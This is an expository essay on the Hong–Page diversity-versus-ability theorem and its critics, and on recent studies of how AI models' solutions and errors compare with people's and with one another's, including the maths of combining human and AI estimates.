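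This result depends on the deadlock rule. If the diversity group carried on, it would also be certain to reach x∗ eventually, because from the worse answer there is always a member who can go straight to the best. The theorem also does not give the size of the gap, which could be tiny if the careless member rarely gets to speak. The ability group still has the property that Hong and Page call diversity, since someone can always move on. Romaniega claims only that a slight change in the assumptions reverses the conclusion, not that the theorem describes real groups.

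The slight change is that Romaniega's diversity group accepts a worse answer, whereas Hong and Page's solvers always reject one. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who bases a defence of democracy on Hong and Page's work, argues that adding an uninformed person to a deliberation will at most delay it, because the discussion filters out bad input. Romaniega replies that Landemore assumes this filtering without showing that it happens.

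Mayo-Wilson similarly observes that adding a member can make a real group worse, whereas in models of Hong and Page's kind it never can. These models guarantee this only if the newcomer waits until everyone else is stuck. A newcomer who goes first might find a modest improvement that leads to a dead end, when another member would have gone directly to the best answer. So a group that checks every proposal correctly can still do worse by accepting a real improvement too soon.

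### What survives

Mayo-Wilson treats Hong and Page's result as a counterexample to the principle that the best team consists of the best individuals. The principle works for a relay race, where a coach should pick the fastest runners, but it probably fails in basketball. Mayo-Wilson conjectures that in 2003 a random selection of professional players would have beaten five clones of Kobe Bryant, then the best player in the league, because the random players would have passed the ball and at least one would have defended.

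This is a claim about what can happen, and the critiques don't refute it. Grim and colleagues also endorse the cautious claim that diversity *can* trump ability, and they report that Kuehn thinks Thompson's other criticisms have little effect on how political theorists use the result. Barrett argues that critics have been too quick to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies. None of this supports a general policy of preferring diverse groups, and Grim and colleagues find that the best agents win on some less random landscapes.

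Romaniega concludes that the theorem requires a "more able" solver, who can improve where others fall short, rather than diversity. This is partly a dispute about words, since anyone who can improve an answer where the others are stuck must differ from them at that point. But the conclusion corrects the idea that difference is valuable in itself. A new member adds nothing by bringing moves the group already has, but may add a great deal by bringing even one it lacks.

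### When solvers really are copies

Thompson and Romaniega both find the theorem's treatment of clones absurd. Thompson writes that ten copies of a house-painting algorithm will paint the same wall ten times, whereas ten people probably would not. Romaniega imagines 100 copies of Terence Tao working on the Navier–Stokes problem. Under the theorem's assumptions, they would achieve no more than one Tao would.

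AI systems, however, are routinely copied. Choosing 50 solvers from six types makes no sense with job applicants, but it is an ordinary decision for a company that rents AI models. The company can run 50 copies of the model with the highest test score or divide the 50 among six models. Thompson devised her game with the die to show how unrealistic the theorem is, but it describes this choice rather well.

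Copies of a model are not quite clones in the theorem's sense. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so two copies can try different approaches to the same problem. A user can also give them different parts of it. The ten thousand software agents that produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof may well have been copies of one model, and running so many would have been pointless if they had all done the same thing.

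Extra copies therefore increase coverage, but mainly by adding moves that the model is reasonably likely to make. If each copy has a one in a hundred chance of trying a certain move, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of a hundred copies will try it, and a thousand copies are almost certain to. If each copy's chance is one in a million, even ten thousand copies have only about a 1 per cent chance. A person or another model that habitually makes this rare move would be more useful than thousands of extra copies, and would leave far fewer failed attempts to check and reject.

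Whether six models would do better than 50 copies of the best one depends on where they get stuck. The theorem assumes that for any answer except the best, at least one of the six can improve on it. If their developers trained them on similar text with similar methods, all six may get stuck in the same places, and the company would gain little by mixing them.

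## On which problems does diversity beat ability?

Every point on the circle in Hong and Page's simulation has a random value, so a good answer gives no clue to where a better one might be. Most problems that people work on have more structure. If a pinch of cumin improves a soup, a slightly larger pinch will probably taste much the same, and an engineer who understood last year's engines has a head start on this year's. Philosophers have since added structure to the simulation to see whether the random group would still win.

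### Luck on a random landscape

The original result holds up well on random circles. Grim and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times, and the random group won nearly every run, with an average score of 94.82 against 92.53 for the best agents. Wallrich (2022) repeated the simulation in *[Re] Groups of diverse problem-solvers outperform groups of highest-ability problem-solvers* and also found that the diverse groups usually won.

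Grim and colleagues doubt, though, that the random agents were beating experts. On one circle, all nine of the best agents had the jumps 4 and 12, but on each of the next two circles, none of the nine best had either jump. Over 100 circles, each jump length appeared in 20 to 30 per cent of the best agents' lists, where chance would give 25 per cent. No jump is much good in general, so they suggest calling these agents the luckiest rather than the best.

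They reserve the word "expertise" for ability that carries over to new problems of the same kind. Someone who is good at judging the fuel efficiency of 2016 cars should also do well with the 2017 models. To test this, they scored all 1,320 agents on two landscapes and calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, which would be 1 if the first set predicted the second perfectly. An earlier version of the paper, *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, by Grim, Singer and colleagues, gives an average correlation of 0.16 for random circles, so an agent's score on one barely predicts its score on the next. The correlation is probably above zero because some lists make agents recheck points they have already rejected. An agent with the list 3, 1, 2 may reject the point three places ahead, move one place, and then check the same point again, which is now two places ahead.

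### Smoother landscapes

Grim and colleagues gave the agents something to be expert in by making neighbouring points similar in height. To smooth a landscape by a factor of x, they gave one point a random height, moved on a random number of places between 1 and 2x, and gave the point there another random height. The points in between lie on a straight line connecting the two. If the first height is 30 and the second, five places on, is 80, the points between them get heights of 40, 50, 60 and 70.

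The table shows results for groups of nine that work as a relay with jumps of up to 12. The correlations come from the earlier version of the paper.

| Smoothing factor | Correlation between scores on two landscapes | Group with the higher average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | Random |
| 1 | 0.89 | Random |
| 2 | 0.96 | Random |
| 3 | 0.98 | Random |
| 4 | 0.98 | About level |
| 6 | 0.98 | Best |

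The crossover point is approximate, and in the Grim and colleagues supplement it falls between smoothing factors of 5 and 6. At a factor of 6, the best group averages 76.0 and the random group 75.6, a small lead compared with the random group's lead of more than two points on the original circle. Both groups score much lower than on the original circle because smoothing widens the valleys, and no agent can jump more than 12 places to cross them.

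Grim and colleagues conclude that diversity beats ability only where it is unclear that the best performers should count as experts. But their own correlations suggest that a random group can beat experts, at least on fairly rough landscapes. At factors of 1 to 3, an agent's score on one landscape predicts its score on another very well, and the random group still wins.

At a factor of 4, nearly all the experts have the jumps 1 and 12, and almost none has 2 or 3. With a jump of 1, an expert can climb a slope without missing the top, and a jump of 12 gives it the best chance of clearing a valley. The third jump is usually 6, 7 or 8, which Grim and colleagues think may help with narrower valleys.

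The random group's defeat is harder to explain. Nine random agents usually have about eleven of the twelve jumps between them, and in roughly 85 per cent of groups these include both 1 and 12, the jumps that matter most to the experts. The other jumps can do harm, though. Suppose the slope in the example reaches its peak of 80 and the next point is 74. An agent at 70 that tries a jump of 2 first will land on 74 and accept it, because 74 is better than 70. Since agents only move clockwise, it has passed the peak and can't go back. Grim and colleagues give this kind of overshooting as the reason the jump of 2 disappears from the experts' lists. It may also explain part of the random group's defeat, since each agent in a relay has to continue from wherever the previous one stopped.

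### Longer jumps, larger groups and open discussion

Diversity beats ability again if the agents can jump further. At a smoothing factor of 8, the best group wins when jumps go up to 12, but the random group wins when they go up to 24. From many such runs, Grim and colleagues derive a very rough rule that the random group does better when the longest possible jump is at least three times the smoothing factor. Their explanation is that when more jumps are possible, the experts' favourite jumps cover a smaller share of them.

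The number three may come from simple geometry. In a series of random heights, one in three is higher than both its neighbours, so if the heights are about x places apart, the peaks are about 3x apart. When the longest jump is shorter than this, an agent mostly needs to climb the slope it is on and get over the next valley, and a few well-chosen jumps are enough. If jumps reach well past the next peak, the agent is choosing among points whose heights are almost unrelated to its own, much as on the random circle, and a wide choice of jumps helps again.

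Larger groups also favour diversity. When Grim and colleagues compared groups of three, six and nine, the best agents had their greatest advantage in the groups of three. This may again be because a small random group is likely to lack at least one of the expert jumps of 1 and 12, while a small group of experts is likely to have both. Only about a third of random trios would have both jumps, compared with 85 per cent of random groups of nine.

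How a group combines its members' searches also matters. In a tournament, all the agents search from the same point at once, then start again from the highest point any of them reached. Using a tournament instead of a relay made little difference in Hong and Page's simulation, but Grim and colleagues found that it made a large difference on smoother landscapes. With jumps of up to 12, random groups in a tournament stay slightly ahead of the best groups at most smoothing factors, including many at which they lose as a relay. One likely reason is that a relay has to continue from its first agent's overshoot, while a tournament discards it if another agent has found a higher point. Near-copies also gain little from a tournament, because they start at the same point and tend to finish together.

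A person who asks several AI systems the same question and develops the best reply is running a kind of tournament. In each round, they have to compare the finished answers and pick the best one, which the simulation does without error.

### Stairways

Reijula and Kuorikoski (2021), in *The diversity-ability trade-off in scientific problem solving*, object to how the original simulation represents both ability and diversity. Ability means little on a random circle, as Grim and colleagues had found, and a diverse group is close to one that has every possible jump. Nearly half of the random groups of ten had all twelve jumps, and few lacked more than two. Such a group can try almost every point within twelve places of its current position. A group of specialists would struggle to match that, however well their jumps suited the circle.

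Their alternative is to lay a staircase over the random values. The steps are points with rising values, and getting from one to the next takes a particular jump. If the steps are 5 or 12 places apart, an agent with both of those jumps can keep climbing, while an agent with only the 5 will eventually face a gap it can't cross. The number of different jumps the staircase requires measures the task's complexity.

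On these landscapes, high-ability groups generally win when the group is small and the staircase needs few different jumps. When the staircase needs three, their lead shrinks as the group grows and disappears in groups of more than ten. At that size, the random groups have again collected nearly every jump, while the high-ability groups have collected more duplicates. Random groups have a slight advantage when the group is large and the staircase is complex. That makes sense if each agent has only three jumps, because no single agent could then climb a staircase that needs four or five, and testing individuals couldn't find one who has the whole method.

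The benefit of diversity also depended on conditions in other simulations. In *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, Reijula used a different landscape model and found that diversity helped only when a scientific community faced sufficiently difficult problems. In *Tolerance to failure unleashes the benefits of cognitive diversity*, a mixture of learning strategies helped simulated groups only when they tolerated failure.

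### Yes-or-no decisions

An earlier model by Hong and Page looks more like real work. An answer is a string of yes-or-no decisions, written as ones and zeros, and a heuristic flips a fixed set of them. For example, a heuristic that flips the last digit turns 101 into 100. The digits could be choices in the design of an engine, where different engineers tend to change different ones.

Reijula and Kuorikoski compared high-ability and random groups in this binary-string model, using strings of 20 decisions with random values. They found no systematic difference between the groups when searches began from random strings and the order of the heuristics varied. The high-ability groups excelled when they started from the same string as in their individual tests and always used their heuristics in the same order, but they were then largely repeating the searches that had qualified them for the group.

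That is weak evidence against diversity, because agents in the model can hardly explore. Two flips of the same digits cancel out, so using heuristic A, then B, then A again gives the same result as using B alone. An agent with four heuristics can therefore reach at most 16 strings, out of more than a million. Reaching more would also help it little. The highest of 16 random values between 0 and 100 averages about 94, and doubling the number of strings within reach by adding a fifth heuristic would raise that only to about 97. Reijula and Kuorikoski conclude that the model represents neither ability nor diversity adequately, and that its heuristics need replacing.

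Michelini and Osorio (2025), in *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?*, also represent answers as strings of binary choices, but their scientists change one choice at a time, and the value of each choice can depend on several others. The scientists also don't all share V. They score some parts of an answer differently, as two climate modellers might if one wanted a global average and the other a regional forecast. These communities do best when members share everything they have tried, including what they rejected, because an approach that is worthless to one scientist may suit another. In a relay, an agent passes on only the point where it stopped. If people and a machine judged answers by different standards, the machine's discarded candidates might be worth seeing, although someone would have to review them.

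### Adding one solver

The practical decision is usually whether to add one member to an existing group, rarely whether to choose nine experts or nine random agents. The mixed groups in the Grim and colleagues supplement are closer to that case. In relays at smoothing factors above 8, a group with one expert and eight random agents outperforms a group chosen for maximum coverage. Performance improves as experts replace more of the random agents, up to seven or eight experts, but drops with nine. In tournaments, the best mixture has only three or four experts. The supplement rescales the scores at each smoothing factor so that the top group gets 1 and the bottom group 0, which hides the size of these differences. The differences may be small, given how close the pure groups were.

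An expert therefore adds most to a group that has none, and an outsider may add more to a group of eight experts than a ninth expert would. In Reijula and Kuorikoski's binary-string simulation, which added solvers with one heuristic each, each new solver contributed less than the one before on average, but more in 12 to 23 per cent of cases, depending on the size of the group.

None of these simulations measured people or AI systems, so any lesson for real teams is an inference from models. In the models, the value of adding a solver depends on whether particular moves work better on the problem, which of those moves the group already has, and how many members it has. A lone researcher with a familiar kind of problem would probably do better to consult the system with the best record on such problems than one chosen because it is unusual. A company with 50 places to fill has more reason to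 mix its models, especially if the task needs more methods than any one model has. Neither the researcher nor the company can measure the smoothing factor of a real problem or list the moves that are missing. Reijula and Kuorikoski point out that a manager who knew which heuristics would help could recruit for those, and that increasing diversity for its own sake would then be a worse strategy.

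## Do AI systems search and err differently from people?

Nobody can list the moves a real team is missing, but researchers can give people and AI systems the same problems and compare the results. If an AI system picks solutions that people seldom pick, or fails where people succeed, it probably searches differently. The same comparison between two AI systems suggests how much the second would add to the first. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI systems differ from people, though in some respects less than the word "alien" implies, and that they differ less from one another than from people.

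### Choosing among correct solutions

Most tests of AI count correct answers, which reveals little about how a solver works because two solvers can get everything right by different routes. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) instead used puzzles with three to eight correct solutions each. The puzzles were easy enough that people and models nearly always solved them, so the study focused on which solution they picked.

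The main study used 100 puzzles, 20 of each of five types. Solvers had to make 24 from four numbers, find a shortest path through a maze, place rooks so that none attacks another, pick a Minesweeper square that must be safe (or must hold a mine), or find a legal place for a digit in a small sudoku. In June 2026, 104 American adults attempted all 100 puzzles and solved 90.5 per cent of them. In June and July, Wang and colleagues also ran three models 100 times each on every puzzle: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. They kept only the correct answers.

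They compared the solvers' choices by total variation distance. If p(j) and q(j) are the shares of two solvers' answers that go to solution j, the distance is

d(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(j) − q(j)|, summed over all the correct solutions.

The distance is 0 if people and the model choose each solution at the same rate, and 1 if they never choose the same one. Suppose people choose a puzzle's four solutions 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the time, and a model chooses them 80, 20, 0 and 0 per cent of the time. The differences add up to 80 percentage points, and the distance is half of that, or 0.4. This means 40 per cent of the model's answers would have to change to match people's. The table gives the averages over all 100 puzzles.

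| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.36 | – | 0.32 |

All three models are closer to one another than to people, although the arithmetic puzzles don't fit this pattern well. The gap is partly because people vary their answers more. On a scale from 0 (always the same solution) to 1 (every solution equally often), people averaged 0.82 and the models between 0.29 and 0.48. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.02 on sudoku, so it nearly always picked the same square. Wang and colleagues also compared which solutions each solver favours, using a measure that ignores differences in spread alone. On this measure, where 1 would mean the same order of preference in the same proportions, the average was 0.66 to 0.73 between models and 0.45 to 0.53 between people and models. The models' favoured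 solutions therefore differ from people's but overlap a good deal.

The comparison of spread is a little unfair to the models, because the human answers to a puzzle came from 104 different people, while each model answered it 100 times. One person who solved the same sudoku 100 times, with no memory of the previous attempts, might also keep choosing the same square. The result shows that 100 runs of one model are a poor substitute for 100 people, but it doesn't show that a model is more rigid than a person. The prompt may also have narrowed the models' choices by asking for the first correct answer that came to mind, but more reasoning effort didn't consistently widen them, and neither did telling the models to answer as a human participant would.

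Other results are better evidence that models search differently from people. The models' choices changed considerably when the researchers mirrored a board, even though mirroring leaves the solutions the same. The board's layout evidently affects which answer a model finds first. A separate group of 417 people showed little of this effect, but the puzzle they had just solved influenced them more than it did the models. People also spent longest on the arithmetic puzzles, which took the models the least reasoning, while mazes took the models the most. Within each type of puzzle, though, mostly the same ones were harder for both people and models.

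### Familiar mistakes in unfamiliar places

A solver that picks unusual solutions to easy puzzles won't necessarily succeed where people fail. Researchers have to compare its mistakes with people's to find out whether it might.

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) asked 142 people and 46 language models about everyday situations. For example, if soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, does the soup get warmer or colder? Both people and models do well on this question. But if the soup is on the table instead, both often fail to answer that it gets colder. People averaged only 71 per cent, and many repeated their mistakes when they saw the same question again. Google's Gemma-4-12b matched people most closely, and tended to do badly on the same categories of question (a correlation of 0.89).

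Two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90 and 87 per cent and resembled people less. A model that stops making common human mistakes will look less human whatever method it uses, so this result is little evidence of alien thought.

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, examined wrong answers to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. In each puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The wrong answers came from more than a thousand people and two models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, the second at three levels of reasoning effort. For each wrong answer, the researchers searched for a short program, adapted from the correct one, that would produce exactly that grid, and they found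 one for roughly half of the answers.

These programs suggest that people and models go wrong in similar ways. Both tend to settle on a rule that is too simple or fits only some of the examples. In one puzzle, the solver should colour the rarest shape red, but many people coloured the rightmost one, which fits the first two examples but not the third. The researchers trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors using these programs. The classifiers did little better than chance for the two set-ups that were more accurate than people, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B at high effort.

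However, people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. Across 400 puzzles, the rank correlation between their success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between the model set-ups. The 0.82 is probably high partly because three of the four set-ups use the same model. In Hong and Page's terms, a solver's value to a group depends on where it gets stuck, whatever the reason. These models could therefore help with puzzles that people find hard, even though the models' mistakes look familiar.

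### Measuring shared mistakes

Two accurate solvers will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Error consistency, a measure that Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, subtracts this expected agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, explain how it works. If the solvers' accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, the share of questions that both get right or both get wrong should be

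c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

If the observed share is c_obs, error consistency is

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Two unrelated models that are each 90 per cent accurate should match on 82 per cent of questions, and two that are each 50 per cent accurate should match on half. If a pair actually matches on 91 per cent, k is 0.5 for the more accurate pair and 0.82 for the less accurate pair. The same raw agreement is much more surprising for the less accurate pair.

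Error consistency counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if one chose B and the other chose D. Goel and colleagues therefore developed a measure called CAPA, which counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to each option. A score of 0 means two models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure: how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, pairs agreed on 60 per cent of these questions on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Nearly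 every pair agreed more often than random choice would produce.

Both teams also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models tended to have higher average CAPA scores. The models were all available by early 2025, such as Meta's Llama 3 series. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) report a similar pattern for newer models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two replies to a prompt was better. On 400 pairs, the three models averaged 92 per cent accuracy, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The correlation was 0.20 for five small open models that were right 66 per cent of the time.

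The highest error correlation between models from different companies comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose outcomes they had probably seen in training. Spiro says the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3, and concludes that the three models are in effect one forecaster with some noise.

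The figure of 0.77 exaggerates the similarity because any two forecasters' errors share the same outcome. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so errors can be correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two people toss separate coins to decide whether to forecast 40 or 60 per cent, and half of the events happen. Their errors have a correlation of 0.96. The human range comes from earlier research on other forecasts, so it isn't a fair comparison unless the calculation and the questions were alike. Spiro did find that all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and this shared bias does not depend on the correlation.

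### Hard questions and faulty answer keys

Error consistency is a sound measure, but it can mislead because it adjusts for a model's overall accuracy and not for the difficulty of each question. Some questions are hard for everyone, so even solvers with nothing else in common will get the same ones wrong.

Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain most of the similarity between models. Goel and colleagues found that models' answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions. When Hossain, Yousefi and Lim adjusted for how often the small open models failed on each item, the average correlation between pairs of leading models stayed at 0.47 on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compares models that sort political texts into categories. In one dataset, the chat-style models'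 sets of errors overlapped by 52 per cent on average, compared with about 13 per cent if the errors were unrelated. But RoBERTa, an older kind of language model, made different predictions, so the texts were not simply hard for every system.

A question can also have one especially tempting wrong option. Kim and colleagues' random level assumes that all the wrong options are equally tempting, which is seldom true of a good exam question. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used the other models' responses to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still shared wrong answers more often than the higher baseline built from these estimates predicted. Some of the remaining excess may come from hard questions, which the baseline does not fully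 account for.

Faulty answer keys are a more serious problem for the claim about the best models. If the official answer is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share a mistake. Checks on weaker models found little effect from faulty keys. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, an audit flagged 5.5 per cent of the answer key, and removing those items changed the average error per item by only about 5 per cent. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10 per cent of their labels at random, and the correlation between the weaker judges hardly changed.

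Bad labels raise the measured error correlation more between two strong judges than between a strong judge and a weak one, because weak judges make many more mistakes of their own. If 4 per cent of the labels were wrong, they could account for half the errors of a judge that scored 92 per cent. Two such judges would show an error correlation of about 0.4 even if their real mistakes were unrelated, while their correlation with a judge that scored 66 per cent would be only about 0.1. Hossain and colleagues found correlations of 0.56 among GPT, Claude and Grok, and 0.07 between leading and small models, so bad labels could explain much of the pattern. The true share of bad labels might be far lower than 4 per cent, but the same problem affects the trend in the two 2025 studies, because faulty questions make up more of a model's apparent errors as it improves. It is fairly clear that different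 models share mistakes, but the evidence that the best models share the most is much weaker.

### Why the models resemble one another

A shared developer or design explains only part of the similarity between models' errors. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that pairs of models from the same company chose the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often, and pairs with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. Pairs with neither in common still agreed far more often than they would have by choosing at random. On Helm, the effect of a shared company was only 2 points. A Google model and one from the company Writer were among the most similar pairs, giving the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two, so company names can be a poor guide to how different two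 models are.

Overlapping training data is a plausible explanation for the models' similar errors, since developers all use large parts of the public internet. Spiro suggests this explanation, but none of these studies tested it by changing only the training data. If it is right, models should also share some errors with the people who wrote the text, but Spiro's evidence for that is thin. Across five topics, the models' biases resembled those of human forecasters on questions settled before ChatGPT's release, but not on later questions. With so few topics, either result could be due to chance.

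Developers also tune their models after training to follow instructions and give answers that people like, which could push different models towards the same habits. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similar mistakes was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions. Hossain and colleagues tested one kind of tuning directly by training three small models to judge replies, and the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. That training was brief and used only about 200 examples, so the result is weak evidence about the much heavier tuning of commercial models. Goel and colleagues also included Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design that most language models use, in a preliminary analysis, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

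Tieman and Markou looked for a way to predict shared failure without knowing how developers had built the models. They collected 50 replies to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of their 38 models, then measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' replies together instead of separately. A large saving means the texts share patterns. They repeated the measurement on scrambled replies and adjusted for the result, to remove any saving that came only from using the same characters equally often.

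Models whose replies had fewer patterns in common also shared fewer wrong answers on the separate benchmarks. The association was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, but it had the same sign on all ten benchmarks. Similarity of meaning alone was not a clear predictor. On a scale where 0 is the chance level, the excess of shared wrong answers fell by about half, from 0.167 in the most similar fifth of pairs to 0.086 in the least similar fifth, so even the least similar models tended to share more wrong answers than chance would predict.

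### One unfamiliar mind or many?

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports that errors in numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same small model and 0.59 between answers from different models. A different model therefore gives a better second opinion than another run of the same one, but it is still far from independent. The paper also reports that models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others.

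Current language models seem more like one unfamiliar mind, consulted many times with some variation, than like many unrelated minds. For someone working alone, the first model probably adds most of the variety, and each further model adds less. This judgement applies to typical models on short questions with known answers. The studies didn't cover systems such as AlphaGo, which were trained differently, or long research problems, where small differences in what a model tries first could lead to very different results. A person who is stuck might also ask a few colleagues, since the 104 people in the puzzle study used the available solutions much more evenly than any of the models.

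## When does adding a different solver improve the group's answer?

Someone with answers from two different solvers can combine them or choose between them. Combining suits numbers, such as forecasts and cost estimates, while choosing suits answers that can't sensibly be averaged, such as designs and proofs. Either way, the hope is for complementarity, meaning that the group does better than its best member alone. This is hard to achieve when one member is much better than the others.

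### Averaging two estimates

An AI system and a builder each estimate how many days a job will take. Neither is biased, so their errors average out to zero over many jobs. The AI's errors have a spread (standard deviation) of 1 day and the builder's a spread of 2 days. If the builder's estimate gets a weight of w and the AI's gets the rest, the variance of the combined error is

(1 − w)²σ₁² + w²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂,

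where σ₁ is the smaller spread, σ₂ the larger one, and ρ the correlation between the errors. A very small weight on the builder removes about 2wσ₁² of the AI's error variance and adds about 2wρσ₁σ₂ because the two errors move together. The builder's own variance hardly matters yet, because it is multiplied by w². The builder therefore helps only if

ρ < σ₁/σ₂.

If a small weight on the builder doesn't help, a larger one won't either. With spreads of 1 and 2, the correlation has to be below 0.5. The best weight is (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂), which gives these results:

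| Error correlation | Best weight on the builder | Error variance at that weight | Error variance of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 14% | 0.91 | 1.45 |
| 0.4 | 6% | 0.99 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.75 |

The AI's error variance alone is 1. At a correlation of 0.2, including the builder's estimate with the best weighting lowers it modestly, to 0.91, while a plain average raises it to 1.45. With these spreads, a plain average beats the AI alone only if the correlation is below −0.25. When the two are equally accurate, a plain average is the best weighting and beats the AI alone at any correlation below 1. Even at the correlation of 0.77 that Spiro measured between leading models, averaging two equally good forecasters would cut the error variance by about 12 per cent.

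In one venture-forecasting tournament, a simple combination of model and human rankings did worse than the best model alone. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes how models and people ranked 30 Kickstarter projects by how much money they would raise. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the outcome, and the best of three investors with business-school training reached 0.45. Combining the two gave 0.67. With only 30 projects, the drop from 0.74 could be chance, but a drop is to be expected when a much weaker judge gets equal weight.

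If each estimate is an average of separate cues, a builder at the threshold knows nothing that the AI doesn't. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people and AI systems as averaging cues in this way. If the AI averages eight equally reliable cues and the builder averages two, the builder's errors have twice the spread. Their errors are uncorrelated if they share no cues and have a correlation of 0.25 if they share one. If both of the builder's cues are among the AI's eight, the correlation is exactly 0.5, which is the threshold.

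A correlation above 0.5 would mean that the builder makes the same mistakes as the AI, only larger, so the best weight on the builder's estimate would be negative. If the builder's estimate is higher than the AI's, the true figure is probably lower than both. That could be useful in principle, but few people would know the correlation well enough to use it this way.

### Disagreement and accuracy

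The same condition can be stated without the correlation. Adding a second forecaster helps only if the average squared difference between the two forecasters' predictions is larger than the gap between their average squared errors. This version also holds for biased forecasters.

*ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, reports Brier scores for market prices, model forecasts and blends of the two. The Brier score is the average squared error of a probability forecast, so lower is better. The market price scored 0.176 and the average of four models scored 0.219, a gap of 0.043. A blend with equal weights scored 0.189, and one that gave the models a fifth of the weight scored 0.179. These scores imply that the average squared difference between the models' forecast and the market price was about 0.034. Because this is smaller than the 0.043 gap, no positive weight on the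 models would have improved on the market price.

Adding a different forecaster is more likely to improve a group's forecast when the members are about equally accurate. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the old identity that the squared error of an average forecast equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. If two forecasters give an event chances of 60 and 90 per cent and it happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. Their average forecast of 75 per cent has a squared error of 0.0625, which is lower by the variance of 0.0225. When forecasts differ, the combined forecast always has a lower squared error than the members' average, but it can still be much less accurate than the best member, as it is here.

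Aitchison and colleagues had five models forecast 113 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, then scored every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among them. The best team took two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was third in accuracy, but its forecasts were less like those of the other leading models, and it was the hardest member to replace. The best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always saying 50 per cent earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points. The exact figures are uncertain because Aitchison and colleagues chose and scored the best team on the same 113 questions and gave no margins of error.

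A weaker model belongs on the team in place of a stronger one only because the stronger models tend to make the same mistakes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if models made independent errors, the best team of a given size would consist of the most accurate ones.

### When the correlation is unknown

A person needs to know how accurate both estimates are and how correlated their errors are to find the best weights. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider someone who knows only part of this. For example, a scientist can easily ask a model to predict the results of many experiments and see how often it agrees with her, but she has to run the experiments to learn how often it is right.

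If she knew everything, any new information in the model's predictions would help her. Since she doesn't, Byun and Wilder look for a rule that beats her own judgement in every case she considers possible. One exists if the model's predictions have at least some minimum positive association with the truth and its errors are not positively correlated with hers. If the errors are positively correlated, a rule that gives the model positive weight works only if

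γ < δ × (the share of her estimates' variance that is noise).

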